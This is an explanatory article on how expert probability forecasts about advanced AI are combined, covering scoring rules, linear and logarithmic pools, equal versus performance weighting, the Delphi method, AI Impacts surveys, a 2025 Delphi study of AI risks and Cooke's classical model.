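# Combining expert forecasts about advanced AI when forecasters differ in knowledge

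## How separate forecasts are combined into one probability

Forecast aggregation, also called opinion pooling, combines several people's probabilities for the same event into one probability. People use it when a decision depends on an event with no long statistical record. Advanced AI has no such record because machines that outperform humans at every task have not yet been built, so organisations ask panels of experts, who disagree widely.

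Suppose five forecasters put the probability of some AI event by a given date at 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 60%. The organisers will usually publish one number. Depending on the rule they use to combine the forecasts, it could be 10%, 12% or 19%. If they give the last forecaster more weight than the others, it could be 25% or 35%.

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely it was that, within ten years, unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reported a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Roughly one respondent in seven said 0%, and about as many said 50% or more. The survey's published headline, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), was a 50% chance of such machines by 2047. To get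 this figure, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's answers and averaged the curves with equal weight. They noted that the confidence band around the average was narrower than the previous year's because more people had answered, and that the predictions themselves had not converged. A pooled forecast can have a narrow confidence band however much the forecasters disagree.

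Most of the forecasts in the debate over pooling AI predictions come from five projects:

- AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024; AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods counts 2,778 replies to around 20,000 invitations in 2023.
- In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had domain experts and superforecasters (generalists with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) debate risks to humanity up to 2100.
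- The same institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and strong forecasters, whose eighth wave the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes.
- A 2025 Delphi study, meaning a survey in which experts answer, see each other's reasoning and answer again, asked more than 270 people about AI risks, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives their mean probabilities of catastrophe.
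- Metaculus is a public website where anyone can forecast and where each user builds up a record.

### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 for an event that will either happen or not. Once the answer is known, forecasters say that the question has resolved. A forecast of 60% is hard to call right or wrong on its own, so scoring rules measure how far it was from the outcome. The usual one is the Brier score:

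(p − x)²

Here p is the forecast, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better. If the event in the example fails to happen, the 2% forecaster scores 0.0004 and the 60% forecaster scores 0.36. If it does happen, they score 0.96 and 0.16. Researchers average the score over many questions because one result is little evidence of either forecaster's skill. Even when forecasters are honest and careful, events they put at 60% should fail to happen four times in ten.

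In *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021) calculate the Brier score by adding the squared error for "it happens" to the squared error for "it does not". This doubles every score compared with counting only one of them, so Brier scores from different papers may be on different scales. Hanea and colleagues also point out that a forecaster's average score depends on how uncertain the events were, which has nothing to do with skill, so comparing two people's averages makes sense only if both answered the same questions.

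Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events an 80% probability, four in five of them happen. Hanea and colleagues measure calibration by sorting a person's forecasts into bins, comparing the stated probability p in each bin with the share s of its events that happened, and averaging (p − s)² over all the forecasts. The result is one component of the average Brier score, and they call the rest refinement.

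Calibration alone is easy to achieve. Suppose Ann and Ben answer the same 100 questions, of which 20 come true. Ann answers 20% to every one. Ben answers 5% to eighty of them, of which four come true, and 80% to the other twenty, of which sixteen come true. Both are perfectly calibrated, but Ann's average Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.07 (lower is better), because Ben could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones.

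What Ben has and Ann lacks is partly informativeness: how far a forecast narrows the possibilities instead of hedging. Hanea and colleagues measure it by the distance of a forecast from 50%, using a standard quantity from information theory, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

p ln(2p) + (1 − p) ln(2(1 − p))

Informativeness is 0 for a forecast of 50% and rises towards 0.69 as the forecast nears 0 or 1. Ann averages 0.19 and Ben 0.43. The formula does not include outcomes, so someone who forecasts 2% for every question gets a high score (0.60) whether or not the events happen. High informativeness is therefore useful only with calibration or accuracy. The measure is also poorly suited to rare events. In the panel of five, the 60% forecaster has by far the most unusual opinion but the lowest informativeness, 0.02, because 60% is close to 50%.

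### Three pooling rules

A pooling function combines individuals' probabilities into a collective probability. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) introduces the idea with three climate experts who answer 30%, 50% and 70%. The common rules all return 50% for this panel because its answers are symmetric around 50%. They give different results for the five AI forecasts, which are lopsided.

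The linear pool is the weighted average of the probabilities:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The weights w are zero or positive and add up to 1. With equal weights, the five forecasts average 97/5, or 19.4%. The 60% forecast contributes 12 of those 19.4 percentage points.

The median is the middle answer, 10%. It would stay at 10% if the highest forecaster had said 11% or 99%.

The logarithmic pool averages log-odds. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so that 20% becomes 0.25, or one to four. The rule takes the natural logarithm of each forecaster's odds, averages the logarithms, and turns the result back into a probability:

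ln(P/(1 − P)) = w₁ ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) + … + wₙ ln(pₙ/(1 − pₙ))

The five forecasters' log-odds are −3.89, −2.94, −2.20, −1.39 and 0.41. Their unweighted average is −2.00, which corresponds to odds of 0.135 and a probability of 11.9%. Averaging the log-odds this way is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds.

The logarithmic pool reacts much more strongly than the linear pool to forecasts near 0 or 1. In *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2023), Neyman and Roughgarden consider one expert at 0.1% and another at 50%, for whom the linear pool gives about 25% and the logarithmic pool about 3%. They defend the lower figure on the assumption that both experts are calibrated. A calibrated expert who says 0.1% must have very strong evidence, while the 50% forecast carries no evidence either way, so the combined forecast should be closer to 0.1%.

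Consistency is another argument for the logarithmic pool. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, adds an amount to the log-odds that depends only on the strength of the evidence. If all five forecasters learn something that multiplies their odds by four, their average log-odds rise by ln 4. The logarithmic pool is therefore 35.1% whether they revise before or after pooling, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. The linear pool is 38.3% if they revise before pooling and 49.1% if they revise after.

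Linear pooling is consistent in that, if a catastrophe can happen in several mutually exclusive ways, the pooled probabilities of those ways add up to the pooled probability of the catastrophe. Dietrich and List set out the underlying theorem. When there are more than two possible states of the world, linear pooling is the only method in which the collective probability of an event depends only on the individual probabilities of that event, and unanimous opinions become the collective opinion.

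The theorem requires each expert's weight to be the same for every event, so an expert can't be given more weight on the events they know best. Suppose one expert gives outcome A 80% and outcome B 20%, a second gives the reverse, and exactly one of the two must happen. If the group uses the first expert's probability for A and the second's for B, the two probabilities add up to 160% instead of 100%.

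In this literature, I think the choice between the rules matters most for how much to trust extreme answers.

If the 2% forecaster had said 0.01% instead, the linear pool would fall only from 19.4% to 19.0%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 11.9% to 4.5%. The larger drop is appropriate if the forecaster knows something that justifies the lower number, but not if 0.01% is a careless way of writing "very unlikely". An answer of exactly 0 makes the logarithmic pool 0, whatever the other forecasters say. A commenter on the forum post *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told* points out that a few experts and superforecasters in the XPT put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at exactly 0.

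Adamczewski had the same problem with the AI Impacts data, where for nearly every year many of the fitted curves were indistinguishable from 0 or 1. One remedy is to cap extreme answers before pooling, but the choice of limit is arbitrary and greatly affects the result. He found that the linear pool of the survey roughly matched a logarithmic pool in which answers below 10% were raised to 10% and answers above 90% were lowered to 90%. The five-forecaster panel behaves similarly, with a logarithmic pool of 18.0% when the 2% and 5% forecasts are raised to 10%. A plain average therefore treats confident experts roughly as if they had never given a probability below 10% or above 90%. Adamczewski considers this an extreme level of distrust, since the survey itself asked for dates at the 10% and 90% levels.

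To combine forecasts about dates, an analyst can fix a year and pool the probabilities, or fix a probability and pool the years. Averaging the years works badly because a few enormous answers can dominate the mean. When respondents were asked how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 and the mean was about 784,000. The median gives the same curve whether the analyst pools probabilities or years. Adamczewski chose it for that reason, with very low confidence that it improved on the mean.

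His comparison also shows that neither the mean nor the median is always more cautious. For the automation of all occupations by 2040 or 2060, most respondents gave very low probabilities and a minority gave high ones, so the mean was far above the median. For 2200, the mean was below the median. For 2080 and 2100, the answers clustered near 0 and near 1, so a pooled probability in between is close to almost nobody's opinion.

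### Unequal weights

Now let the 60% forecaster have half of the weight and the other four an eighth each. The linear pool rises to 34.6% and the logarithmic pool to 25.0%. (A weighted median also exists, but this panel has exactly half of its weight at 20% or below and half at 60%, so any number between the two would qualify.) Hanea and colleagues treat a pooled forecast as a virtual expert, which can be scored like a real one:

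| Pool | Probability | Brier score if the event does not happen | Brier score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, equal weights | 19.4% | 0.038 | 0.650 |
| Median | 10.0% | 0.010 | 0.810 |
| Logarithmic, equal weights | 11.9% | 0.014 | 0.776 |
| Linear, half the weight on 60% | 34.6% | 0.120 | 0.427 |
| Logarithmic, half the weight on 60% | 25.0% | 0.062 | 0.563 |

In this panel, the choice of weights affects the combined probability more than the choice of pooling rule. Switching between the equal-weight linear and logarithmic pools changes it by 7.5 points, while the new weights change it by 13 to 15. Whether it rises or falls depends on which forecaster the organisers favour. With half of the weight on the 2% forecaster, the linear pool gives 12.9% and the logarithmic pool 6.2%. Favouring one forecaster could improve the pool a lot or damage it as much, depending on whether the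 reasons for doing so are good.

### Exchangeability and anonymity

A pool treats forecasters as exchangeable if swapping two people's answers leaves the result unchanged. All three equal-weight pools do this, but the weighted ones do not. If the forecaster with half of the weight swaps their 60% answer for another forecaster's 2%, the linear pool drops from 34.6% to 12.9%. A pool that treats forecasters as exchangeable can still respond more to some answers than to others. With equal weights, an extreme answer moves the logarithmic pool a lot and the median hardly at all, but it doesn't matter who gave the answer.

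Whether forecasters should be weighted equally depends on what the combined forecast is for. Dietrich and List distinguish a procedural aim, where the collective opinion should represent the members fairly, from an epistemic one, where it should reflect the evidence or track the truth. Fair representation may require equal weights even when some members are more competent, while tracking the truth requires giving the more competent members more weight. Equal weights therefore make sense in a survey meant to describe what AI researchers believe. They are harder to justify when the goal is to estimate how likely an event is, at least if there is a way to tell who knows more.

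People often run exchangeability together with anonymity, and "anonymous" has three meanings here.

Anonymity can mean that panellists do not know who said what. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes how experts in the 2025 Delphi study rated each risk anonymously, saw their peers' reasoning and then revised their ratings, which limits the pressure to conform. Forecasts collected this way can still be weighted unequally. Hanea and colleagues worked partly with a similar procedure, in which people estimate anonymously, discuss, and estimate again. They then gave participants unequal weights based on factors including their reasoning, prior knowledge and openness to changing their minds.

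Reporting only a combined forecast can mean that readers do not know who said what. The Delphi study's organisers removed identities and reported only aggregates, which according to MIT Sloan limited the potential for individual interests to influence the results. Other projects disclose more about their participants. The acknowledgments of *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), an expert survey about AI systems that might have experiences, name 26 participants who agreed to be named and thank the others anonymously, without linking anyone to a number.

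Finally, anonymity can mean that the pooling rule ignores who made each forecast. Only this form of anonymity makes forecasters exchangeable, and the other two protections don't require it. For example, an organiser can give each panellist a code, record their forecasts and past scores under it, compute weights from the scores, and publish the pooled result without names.

Outsiders can do less, and how much they can do depends on what the organisers release. The post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* announced the release of anonymised individual responses, which allowed Adamczewski to replace the mean with the median. To replace equal weights with performance weights, he would also have needed each respondent's score on questions that had already resolved.

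## The case for counting every forecaster equally

Most people who defend equal weights accept that some forecasters know more than others. They argue that organisers seldom have a reliable way to tell which ones, and that weights based on a wrong guess make the combined forecast worse. This argument applies well to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what humans can). As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts cannot have a track record on AGI, however much they know about AI systems.

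### Why the Delphi method hides identities

The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method, which uses repeated questionnaires and controlled feedback and is meant to draw the most reliable consensus from a group of experts. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) describes an experiment with the method.

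Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, described three problems with having experts discuss a question face to face instead. Whoever talks most sways the group, though how much people talk has very little correlation with how much they know. Much of the discussion serves individual or group interests and has little to do with the question. People also conform, and the psychologist Solomon Asch had shown that group pressure can badly distort individual judgment.

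Delphi has a remedy for each of these problems. Anonymous questionnaires reduce the influence of dominant individuals, and controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk. A statistical summary, usually the median, removes the need for everybody to agree by the end. Dalkey thought the summary's more important benefit was probably that it represents every member's opinion.

His list does not include pressure from employers, but later users of the method have added it. *Strategic equity compensation*, a Delphi study of paying staff in company shares, argues that people who give neither name nor affiliation can answer without worrying about the hierarchy in their organisation. Similarly, an engineer at an AI company may not want to be quoted giving a 30% chance of catastrophe, and a campaigner against AI may not want to be quoted giving 1%. Hiding names may not be enough, since panellists who see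 each other's institutions can still defer to authority, according to *The Same Instrument, Differently Tuned?* Another drawback of anonymity, according to the reporting guidance in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, is that nobody is accountable for their answer.

Dalkey's evidence that anonymous polling works better than discussion is suggestive but thin. He split ten graduate students into two groups of five and gave them twenty almanac questions, such as "How many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965?" Each group discussed half of the questions and answered the other half by questionnaire. The questionnaire median was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group's consensus on 7, a difference that is not statistically significant. In another experiment, with 23 people, anonymous feedback improved the median on 8 questions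 and worsened it on 4. A round of discussion afterwards improved it on 9 and worsened it on 8. The most lopsided result came from Campbell's study of 16 short-range economic forecasts, in which Delphi groups did better on 13 and groups free to work as they liked did better on 2.

RAND later published a much harsher review, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974). Sackman called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and wanted to replace it with more rigorous questionnaires.

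Even if Delphi works, that does not show that every answer should count equally, so the argument for equal weights has to come from statistics. Helmer, whom RAND's catalogue lists as Helmer-Hirschberg, was already using unequal weights in the 1960s. Brown and Helmer-Hirschberg (1964), in *Improving the Reliability of Estimates Obtained from a Consensus of Experts*, computed a Delphi consensus from people's ratings of their own competence. Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), in *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, listed differential weights among the method's refinements.

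### What averaging guarantees

Dalkey starts from a panel of "indistinguishable experts", meaning the organisers have no grounds for thinking one knows more than another. The organisers can either pick one expert at random or pool the answers. Dalkey calls it a near-tautology that pooling is at least as good, because the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the panel's answers.

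For the linear pool and the Brier score there is an exact version:

pool's score = average of the members' scores − variance of their forecasts

In the earlier panel of five, whose forecasts run from 2% to 60%, the members' average score is 0.083 and the pool's is 0.038 if the event does not happen. If it does, the scores are 0.695 and 0.650. The pool's score is better by 0.045 either way, which is the variance of the five forecasts. This result requires no assumption about skill, honesty or independence. However, the pool is guaranteed to beat only the members' average score, not every member's. The 2% forecaster beats the pool if the event does not happen, and the 60% forecaster beats it if the event does, so organisers who knew which of them to trust would do better to use that person's forecast alone.

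Averaging reduces error more when forecasters' errors are independent. If those errors are also equally large and centred on zero, the average of n forecasts has 1/n of the expected squared error of a single forecast. With a typical individual error of 20 percentage points, the average of 100 people is typically off by 2 points. If all 100 have also read the same misleading article, which raises each forecast by 10 points, the average is off by about 10.2 points. Almost all of that error is shared, and no choice of weights would remove the shared part.

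Dalkey's students showed both effects. The average error kept falling as groups grew to 29 people, the largest size he used. But the errors were larger than random scatter around the right answers would produce, so the group estimates also contained what he called an appreciable amount of bias.

Dalkey also tested whether some students were better than others. Over twenty questions, the worst were off by an average factor of about 8 and the best by about 1.6. When he reassigned the same answers to the students at random and scored the shuffled sets, the spread was similar except at the extremes, mainly among the worst scorers. He concluded that differences in ability exist but are "heavily masked by chance". Students' accuracy on the odd-numbered questions correlated at about 0.4 to 0.6 with their accuracy on the even-numbered ones, so a score on ten questions predicts the score on the next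 ten, but poorly.

Earlier RAND studies found that background knowledge had a small but significant effect on how well people predicted, and that most of this effect disappeared when the researchers combined the predictions. If that holds generally, organisers may lose little by ignoring who knows more. But the participants were students guessing at almanac facts, and differences in knowledge may be much larger among AI experts.

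### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists have tested unequal weights on far more data. They often have dozens of models forecasting the same quantity, such as a country's output growth, with a long record of each model's errors. From that record they can calculate the weights that would have worked best. In theory those weights should beat a plain average, but they often don't.

Stock and Watson named this the forecast combination puzzle in 2004, as *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) recounts. They combined forecasts of output growth in seven countries, using data from 1959 to 1999 and up to 73 predictors per country. The best weighting schemes were often those that adapted little or not at all to the data, according to *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017). Clemen had already reviewed more than 200 articles in 1989 and concluded that the simple average should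 be the benchmark for other methods, as *Bayesian forecast combination using time-varying features* (2021) reports.

The standard explanation, which Smith and Wallis offered in 2009, is that estimating the weights adds error and gains little if the best weights are close to equal. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors with variances of 1 and 1.5. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which give an expected squared error of 0.600. Equal weights give 0.625, only 4% worse. An analyst estimating the weights from a short record might easily come up with 80% and 20%, which give 0.700.

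Claeskens and co-authors took this further in 2016 by treating weights estimated from data as random quantities. *Forecast combinations* (2022) explains that the combined forecast can then be biased even if every individual forecast is unbiased, and that its variance can be larger than with fixed weights. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions another possible cause, which is that the process being forecast may change, so that weights fitted to the past no longer suit the present. That seems a serious worry for AI because the field changes so quickly.

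The puzzle is weaker evidence for equal weights than it appears. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that when two combinations of the same models are compared, noise from the models themselves can hide even large differences due to the weights. Some studies that found fitted weights "no better" may therefore have been unable to detect an improvement. Most of this literature is also about statistical models that forecast quantities, whereas panels on AI consist of people who give probabilities.

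Hanea and colleagues studied people's probabilities directly, and their results go somewhat against equal weighting. Most of their unequal weightings outperformed both the simple average and the median, but the margins were mostly small, and most methods were very close in accuracy, calibration and informativeness. They warn that it takes many more test questions to measure skill reliably from probabilities than from estimates of quantities. Equal weights look like a good default when forecasters have a short record or none, but a poor one when they have a long record on similar questions.

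### The Delphi study of 272 AI experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues applied Delphi and equal weighting to AI risk on a large scale in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (June 2026). They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025.

The researchers recruited experts by inviting people from a database they had compiled, taking nominations from participants, letting people nominate themselves through a public form, and contacting specific people through professional networks. To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant role or at least three substantive research contributions on AI governance and risk. Among those who stated an employer, 45% worked at universities and 4% at companies building the most advanced AI.

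The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Each expert gave probabilities only for the risks they said they had relevant knowledge of, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Each expert did this once assuming that governments and organisations carry on as usual, and once assuming that they take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions.

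Of the 272 experts, 214 (79%) completed all three rounds. A Delphi panel can change as experts drop out, because those who leave may be busier than the rest or disagree more with the emerging view.

The results are panel means, in which every rater of a risk counts equally:

| Risk, business as usual | Mean probability of catastrophe by 2030 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
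| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

The mean was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With pragmatic precautions, it stayed above 10% for five risks and at 5% or more for all 24. Adding these numbers up would be a mistake because the risks overlap and the experts did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe occurs.

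Some panellists may work for organisations with a commercial or political stake in AI, and Saeri and colleagues rely on anonymous, aggregate reporting to limit the influence of such interests. Averaging limits the influence of any one person, since an expert who exaggerates by 50 percentage points moves the mean by 1.5 points in a group of 34 and by 0.3 points in a group of 163. But if a third of the panellists share a bias and exaggerate by 15 points, the mean rises by 5 points however large the panel is.

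Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. Their panellists are specialists in AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and may be less well calibrated than people who have one. The researchers chose them because generalist forecasters lack the technical knowledge to tell 24 risks apart. They also note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own specialism. Those errors would all be in the same direction, so averaging would not cancel them. The 95% intervals do not account for them either, because the intervals only describe how much the mean might vary with another set of similar experts.

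The researchers checked their results against forecasting platforms and found them broadly consistent "within an order of magnitude". This is a loose test, since a platform forecast of 2.2% would count as consistent with the panel's 21.5%. The researchers describe the means as summaries of what experts believe, which is the safest way to read them.

The design isn't purely equal weighting either, because an expert who claims no knowledge of a risk has zero weight on it. The pool therefore depends on how experts judge their own competence. All 272 experts also picked the three risks that worried them most. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in that list but twentieth in severity, a ranking that used only experts with relevant knowledge. The two rankings also came from different questions, so the gap can't be attributed to the zero weights alone.

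### How AI Impacts averages its respondents

The AI Impacts surveys come closer to counting every forecaster equally. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve that starts at zero and climbs towards 100%, to three points from each researcher's answers. Half of the respondents gave the number of years until the chance of machines outperforming humans at every task would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of this happening within 10, 20 and 40 years.

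Averaging the 1,714 curves is an equal-weight linear pool for every future year, and the headline date of 2047 is when the mean curve crosses 50%. If three people give probabilities of 95%, 45% and 10% for a given year, their pooled probability is 50%, although they would each name very different dates.

Grace and colleagues also gave equal weight to the two versions of the question, because nobody knows which wording produces better forecasts. The pooled date was 17 years away for people asked for years and 34 years away for people asked for probabilities. Using only one version would have moved the headline date to about 2040 or 2057.

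There were also few obvious grounds for favouring some respondents over others. Respondents' citation counts and years in the field had no significant effect on when they expected such machines, so weighting by seniority would probably have made little difference to the forecast date.

Among people who had thought a lot about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought little about it. Grace and colleagues note that thinking may improve predictions, or worried people may simply think about the subject more. An organiser who gave more weight to people who had thought more might therefore be favouring those who were already worried.

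Grace and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, AI researchers have no unusual skill at forecasting, but that averages of many noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate. The questions that have resolved can be used to check whether the averages of their respondents' guesses have been accurate.

### Who chooses the panel

The main objection to equal weighting is that it is itself a choice of weights, made by whoever picks the panel. Suppose four AI risk researchers each put the probability of a catastrophe at 30%, and four AI engineers each put it at 6%. Now double one group, with the newcomers giving the same answers as their colleagues:

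| Panel | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 risk researchers, 4 engineers | 18% | 14.2% | 18% |
| 8 risk researchers, 4 engineers | 22% | 18.5% | 30% |
| 4 risk researchers, 8 engineers | 14% | 10.7% | 6% |

Nobody's forecast changes from row to row, and everybody counts equally in each one. Yet doubling the number of risk researchers has exactly the same effect on the linear and logarithmic pools as keeping the original eight people and giving each risk researcher twice the weight of an engineer. The median is good at resisting a single extreme answer, but it is the most sensitive of the three to who was invited.

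*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes an older survey, with answer years starting at 2012, in which something like this happened. Four groups estimated the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing. The median was 2040 among attendees of conferences on AGI, and 2048, 2050 and 2050 in the other three groups. The pooled median was also 2040, the same as for the AGI conference attendees, who were the largest group. The average of the four medians, which counts each group once, is 2047.

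Recent panels may be biased in opposite directions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may contain too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential, while Saeri and colleagues suspect their panel may contain too many who are worried about AI. Forecasts also differed by background in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than the others did.

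Defenders of equal weights can reply that every pool has this problem. Performance weights also start from a panel that somebody picked, and doubling the size of a group still doubles its total weight unless the organisers correct for it. With unequal weights, the organisers must also choose how to set the weights, and if they do this after seeing the answers, they can favour the people they agree with, even without meaning to. With equal weights, the only choice left to dispute is whom to invite, and outsiders can check that if the organisers publish their recruitment rules.

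This reply works best when the organisers survey a defined population. Grace and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and 15% of the people they reached replied. The previous survey had covered only two of the six venues, but in 2023 respondents from those two had opinions very similar to those of the full sample, so adding the other four seems to have made little difference. The researchers also checked whether people who replied differed from people who didn't, and found no sign of a large difference.

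The reply is weaker for the Delphi study, because there is no list of everyone who understands AI risk. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 people from their database or on a participant's nomination, and 163 of them completed the survey. The rest of the panel came through the public form and targeted outreach. Saeri and colleagues suggest re-weighting future samples to represent stakeholders better, which would require deciding how many engineers, economists and policy researchers a representative panel should contain.

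## The case for weighting by scored test questions

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, a method that tests experts to find out who deserves more weight. Experts answer the target questions, which the organisers care about, and about ten test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers already know or will know soon. The organisers score each expert on the test questions and use the scores to weight the experts' answers to the target questions. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, trace the scoring to a 1988 paper and list uses in volcanology, public health, aeronautics and investment banking.

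### How the classical model works

The experts estimate quantities, such as the best AI model's score on some benchmark at the end of March. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. An expert who answers 60, 70 and 85 thinks there is a 5% chance that the score will be below 60, a 50% chance that it will be below 70, and a 95% chance that it will be below 85.

The three values divide the scale into four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, over many questions 5% of the true values should fall in the lowest interval, 45% in each of the middle two, and 5% in the highest. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formula that compares these expected shares (p) with the actual shares (s) over M test questions:

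r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty interval adds nothing to the sum. If the true values fall exactly as expected, r is 0, and it grows as they depart from that pattern. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get an r at least this large by chance. The analyst calculates this probability, a p-value, from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

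The information score measures how tightly an expert's answers concentrate the probability. For each question, the analyst takes the range from the lowest to the highest value that anybody on the panel gave, stretches it to include the true value if necessary, and adds 10% at each end. If q₁ to q₄ are the shares of this range that the expert's four intervals cover, the score is:

0.05 ln(0.05/q₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/q₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/q₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/q₄)

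On a range from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. One who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15, so halving the width roughly doubles the score. Much wider answers of 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, because they put 45% of the probability between 15 and 17.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the average information score, but it is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' whole probability distributions (a linear pool). Averaging the percentiles instead is simpler but can give absurd results. If one expert is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11, their averaged percentiles run from 5 to 6, a range that both experts consider unlikely.

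The cut-off is there to encourage honesty. With it, experts who want as much weight as possible do best in the long run by stating what they really believe, as Cooke (2022) explains in *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*. The theory does not determine how high the cut-off should be. Some analysts set it at 0.05 or 0.01. Others try several levels and keep the one whose pool scores best on the test questions, which typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight. In 15 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, a single expert had all the weight. They say this was usually because adding a second expert did not improve the pool, and less often because only one expert had done well.

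Analysts can also let an expert's weight vary from question to question by using the information score for each question instead of the average. Experts who know little about a question can then reduce their weight on it by giving a wide range. Dietrich and List's theorem implies that the pooled answers to logically related questions may then be inconsistent.

### An example with ten test questions

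Suppose Clara, David and Eva each answer ten test questions, and the cut-off is 0.05:

| Expert | True values in the four intervals | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 1.0 | 0.68 | 54% |
| David | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 0.59 | 46% |
| Eva | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | 0% |

Clara's shares are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0, so her r is 20 × (0.069 − 0.047 + 0.053), or about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly 68% of the time. Eva's r is about 15, which a perfectly calibrated expert would reach only 0.2% of the time. Six of the ten true values fell outside her 90% ranges, when she should have expected one.

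Eva gives the narrowest ranges. She would have a third of the weight in an equal-weight pool, but here she has none, and she would have only 0.3% without the cut-off. To match Clara's weight, she would need an information score about 380 times Clara's. Information scores within a panel usually differ by a factor of three or less, so an overconfident expert cannot make up for poor calibration by giving even narrower ranges.

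The difference between Clara and David means much less. Even the best possible result on ten questions, with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true values falling in the four intervals, scores only 0.83. Hanea and Nane describe two experts who gave identical 90% ranges on ten questions. One scored 0.83. The other gave middle values that were exactly right on four questions, but scored 0.39 because the method counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below. Hanea and Nane advise treating any score above about 0.05 as good and not reading much into differences above that level. Yet the weights are proportional to the scores, so the expert with four exact middle values would get less than half the other's weight.

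Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts. He considers ten a reasonable compromise because large differences are common and more questions would burden the experts.

### How well the weights have worked

The differences are large. Colson and Cooke looked at 320 experts from the 33 studies, which date from 2006 to March 2015. All were established in their fields, but 233 had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third scored below 0.0001.

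One of the studies looked at the damage that invasive species from ocean-going ships do to the Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions about figures that US agencies had not yet published, such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The equal-weight pool scored 0.044, while the performance-weighted pool, which gave weight to only two experts, scored 0.93. Both pools gave similar middle estimates of the damage, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

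A pool should do well on the questions used to set its weights, so scoring it on those questions makes the method look better than it is. A fair test uses other questions, but the target questions seldom resolve in time, so researchers calculate the weights from some of the test questions and score the pool on the rest.

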